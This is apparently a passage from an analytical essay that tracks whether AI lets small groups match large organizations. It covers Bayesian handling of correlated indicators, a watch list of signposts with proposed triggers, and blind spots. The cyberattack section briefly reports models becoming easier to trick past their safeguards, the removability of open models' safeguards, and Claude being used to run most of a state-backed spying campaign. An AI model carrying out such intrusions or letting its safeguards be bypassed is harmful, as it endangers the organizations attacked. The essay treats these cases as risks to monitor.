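Suppose an analyst gives a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that small groups are gaining the power of large organizations. The analyst then gets three readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the readings are independent, the odds become 64 to 19, or 77 percent. If a single other cause produces all three readings whenever it produces one, they count as only one reading, and the odds become 4 to 19, or 17 percent.

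Most real cases fall in between. The analyst has to ask how much more likely the second reading is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, given that the first has already appeared. If the second reading then turns up 95 percent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 80 percent when it is false, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The two readings together raise the probability of the hypothesis from 5 to 20 percent.

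Several pairs of indicators are likely to share a cause:

- Investors' enthusiasm for AI raises start-ups' valuations, and the money can pay for growth that raises their run rates.
- Outsourcing raises a company's revenue per employee and can also move the company into a smaller size class.
- Promoters of crypto tokens have reasons to inflate both agents' payments and the number of registered agents.
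- A new model can raise test scores and lower the price of a fixed capability on the same day, whoever ends up using it.

The eleven low-budget Democrats who won House seats in 2026 also count as roughly one data point, because the same national swing helped them all. Audited company accounts and election margins are a better pair of indicators, since an error in one is unlikely to appear in the other. A strong economy could still move both, so analysts would need to compare small groups with large ones in each.

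### A short watch list

The thresholds below are proposals. Nobody has tested them against past data, and analysts should fix them before the next readings arrive.

| Signpost | Latest reading | Proposed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI on real work | Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of it | Epoch accepts half of one public model's work unrevised |
| Open-model delay | About 4 months overall, 6 to 7 in cybersecurity | Over 12 months overall, or under 3 in cybersecurity |
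| Firms that pass $100 million in booked revenue with fewer than 50 workers, contractors included | No published count | Their share of all firms passing $100 million doubles in two years |
| Unsecured bank credit per employee at firms with fewer than 50 employees | Not published | Rises by half relative to larger firms in two years |
| Share of British business revenue at firms with fewer than 50 employees | 34.0 percent at the start of 2025 | Rises by 2 points in two years while their share of jobs does not rise |
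| Margins of campaigns with very few paid staff | No matched study | Average 3 points better than matched campaigns in two successive elections |

AI on real work comes first because it gives the earliest warning that ordinary customers could hand whole jobs to AI. Hong found that even the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index fell short of the employee standard, so this trigger is harder to meet than a benchmark record. An open-model delay of more than a year would instead mean that insiders at AI companies were pulling ahead of everyone else, including small groups.

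The count of small firms that pass $100 million in revenue deserves the most new work, because it corrects for run rates, uncounted contractors and booms in new companies. Tax offices could compile most of the data, and a short survey could count the contractors.

The thresholds for British business and for elections are based on some arithmetic. A 2-point rise would more than reverse small firms' recent loss of share, and a modest-sized study could detect a 3-point effect on margins. The other thresholds are rougher guesses.

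If each of the six signposts has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47 percent and the chance of two or more is 11 percent. One trigger should therefore prompt only small steps, such as adding questions on contractors and agents to a business survey. Analysts should change their overall view only after two triggers that are unlikely to share a cause, at least one of them based on booked revenue, credit or votes.

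### Cyberattacks and other blind spots

The watch list barely covers the power to coerce. A small group that could shut down hospitals or a power grid could extract money or concessions from people who never agreed to deal with it. It would have no reason to file accounts, and the public might not learn of its power until it attacked.

thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rates both models, which are already on sale, at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI adds safeguards meant to stop customers from using the models this way, but it had to adjust what both models refuse to do after finding that they had become easier to trick. Once an open model is equally capable, anyone can remove its safeguards. At the current delay between closed and open models,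 defenders have perhaps six or seven months to fix the flaws that the best closed models can find, and less if attackers get around the safeguards. This is why the cybersecurity delay has its own trigger.

A better measure would record the number of people behind each serious intrusion and what they gained. Police and security companies learn some of this in investigations but publish it unevenly. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. Even if only a few people ran the campaign, counting them as a small group would be wrong because a state appears to have backed them.

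The list also has no signpost for military force or automated policing, and campaign margins cover only one kind of persuasion. The list would not pick up a few people who used AI to sway a regulator or to run enough invented commentators to fill a newspaper. A one-person trading firm that kept its profits quiet would show up only in its tax returns, if at all.
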